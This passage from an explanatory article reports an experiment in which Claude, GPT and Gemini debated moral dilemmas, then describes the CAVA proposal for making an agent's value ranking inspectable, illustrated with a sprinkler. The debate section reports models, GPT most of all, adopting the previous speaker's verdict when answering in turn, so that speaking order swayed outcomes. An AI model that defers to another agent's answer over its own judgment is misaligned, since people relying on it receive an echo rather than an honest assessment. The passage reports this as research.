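|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
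| Claude and Gemini | about half | over a third | about a tenth | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

In the *round-robin* format, the models answered in turn, so the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT, which rarely changed its verdict in the other format, now often followed the previous speaker. GPT and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT did. When they answered independently, they had agreed on 66% of the dilemmas. With all three models, nearly every debate ended in consensus.

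The speaking order could also affect the verdict. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of the three-way debates ended in a verdict clearing the person who had posted the dilemma. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Another language model labelled each explanation with up to five of 48 values. GPT referred more often to personal boundaries, autonomy and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini emphasized empathy and constructive dialogue more. Two models that agreed on a verdict typically shared about three of their five values. In synchronous debates that began with disagreement, the overlap in values grew by 30–60% if the models reached consensus and by only 6–17% if they did not.

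Values and verdicts therefore converge at the same time, but this does not show whether one causes the other. A model that adopts the other speaker's verdict may be repeating the reasons it has just read. An observer who infers the model's ranking from its last message could mistake the other speaker's values for the model's.

In value-based argumentation, the order of speaking makes no difference once the graph and the rankings are fixed. To measure agreement between agents, one should therefore collect their verdicts and reasons before they see each other's answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so the result for a single dilemma could change on another run. They note that newer models, which reason before they answer, may behave differently.

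### Making a ranking inspectable

A developer can build an agent so that anyone can read its value ranking instead of inferring it from the agent's behaviour. In 2026, McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *CAVA* (Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment). Their method connects each of the agent's *options* to measurable *features* of the outcome, and these features to values. *Perspectives* specify which outcomes are better for a given value and which values come first.

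One example is a garden sprinkler that can switch on or stay off. The features are whether the garden gets watered and how much water the sprinkler uses. A watered garden serves the value of functioning, and using no water serves conservation. By default, functioning ranks above conservation.

Each argument names an option, a feature and the chain of values that the feature affects, so two options and two features give four arguments:

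| | Whether the garden gets watered (functioning) | How much water it uses (conservation) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on | *A*₁ | *A*₃ |
| Stay off | *A*₂ | *A*₄ |

*A*₁ attacks *A*₂ because switching the sprinkler on waters the garden and leaving it off does not. *A*₄ attacks *A*₃ because leaving it off saves water. *A*₁ also attacks *A*₄ because functioning ranks above conservation. None of these attacks is mutual, so only *A*₁ is acceptable and the sprinkler switches on.

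When it rains, a separate rule adds the fact that the garden gets watered even if the sprinkler stays off, and removes the preference for functioning over conservation. *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₄ are then all acceptable. Staying off serves both values, while switching on serves only functioning, so the sprinkler should stay off.

Anyone who disagrees with the decision can see whether to dispute the forecast, the ranking or the effect of rain on the garden. The ranking changes only when a written rule applies, so it cannot weaken during a conversation as a value set by a prompt can. Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 papers in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* and found it unclear whether preferences should be fixed in advance or adapt to the situation. CAVA allows both, as long as someone has written a rule for each situation in which the ranking should change.

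McKinlay and colleagues have so far described CAVA only for a single agent and have not built software for it. Its results are also hard to compare with the standard model's, because an argument in CAVA is acceptable only if it itself attacks all its attackers. In Coleman's version of the insulin case, for example, the argument from compensation could no longer defend the argument that Hal may take the insulin.

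Even when people can inspect an agent's ranking of values, someone assigned that ranking. The sprinkler's designer ranked functioning first, but the garden's owner may care more about saving water.
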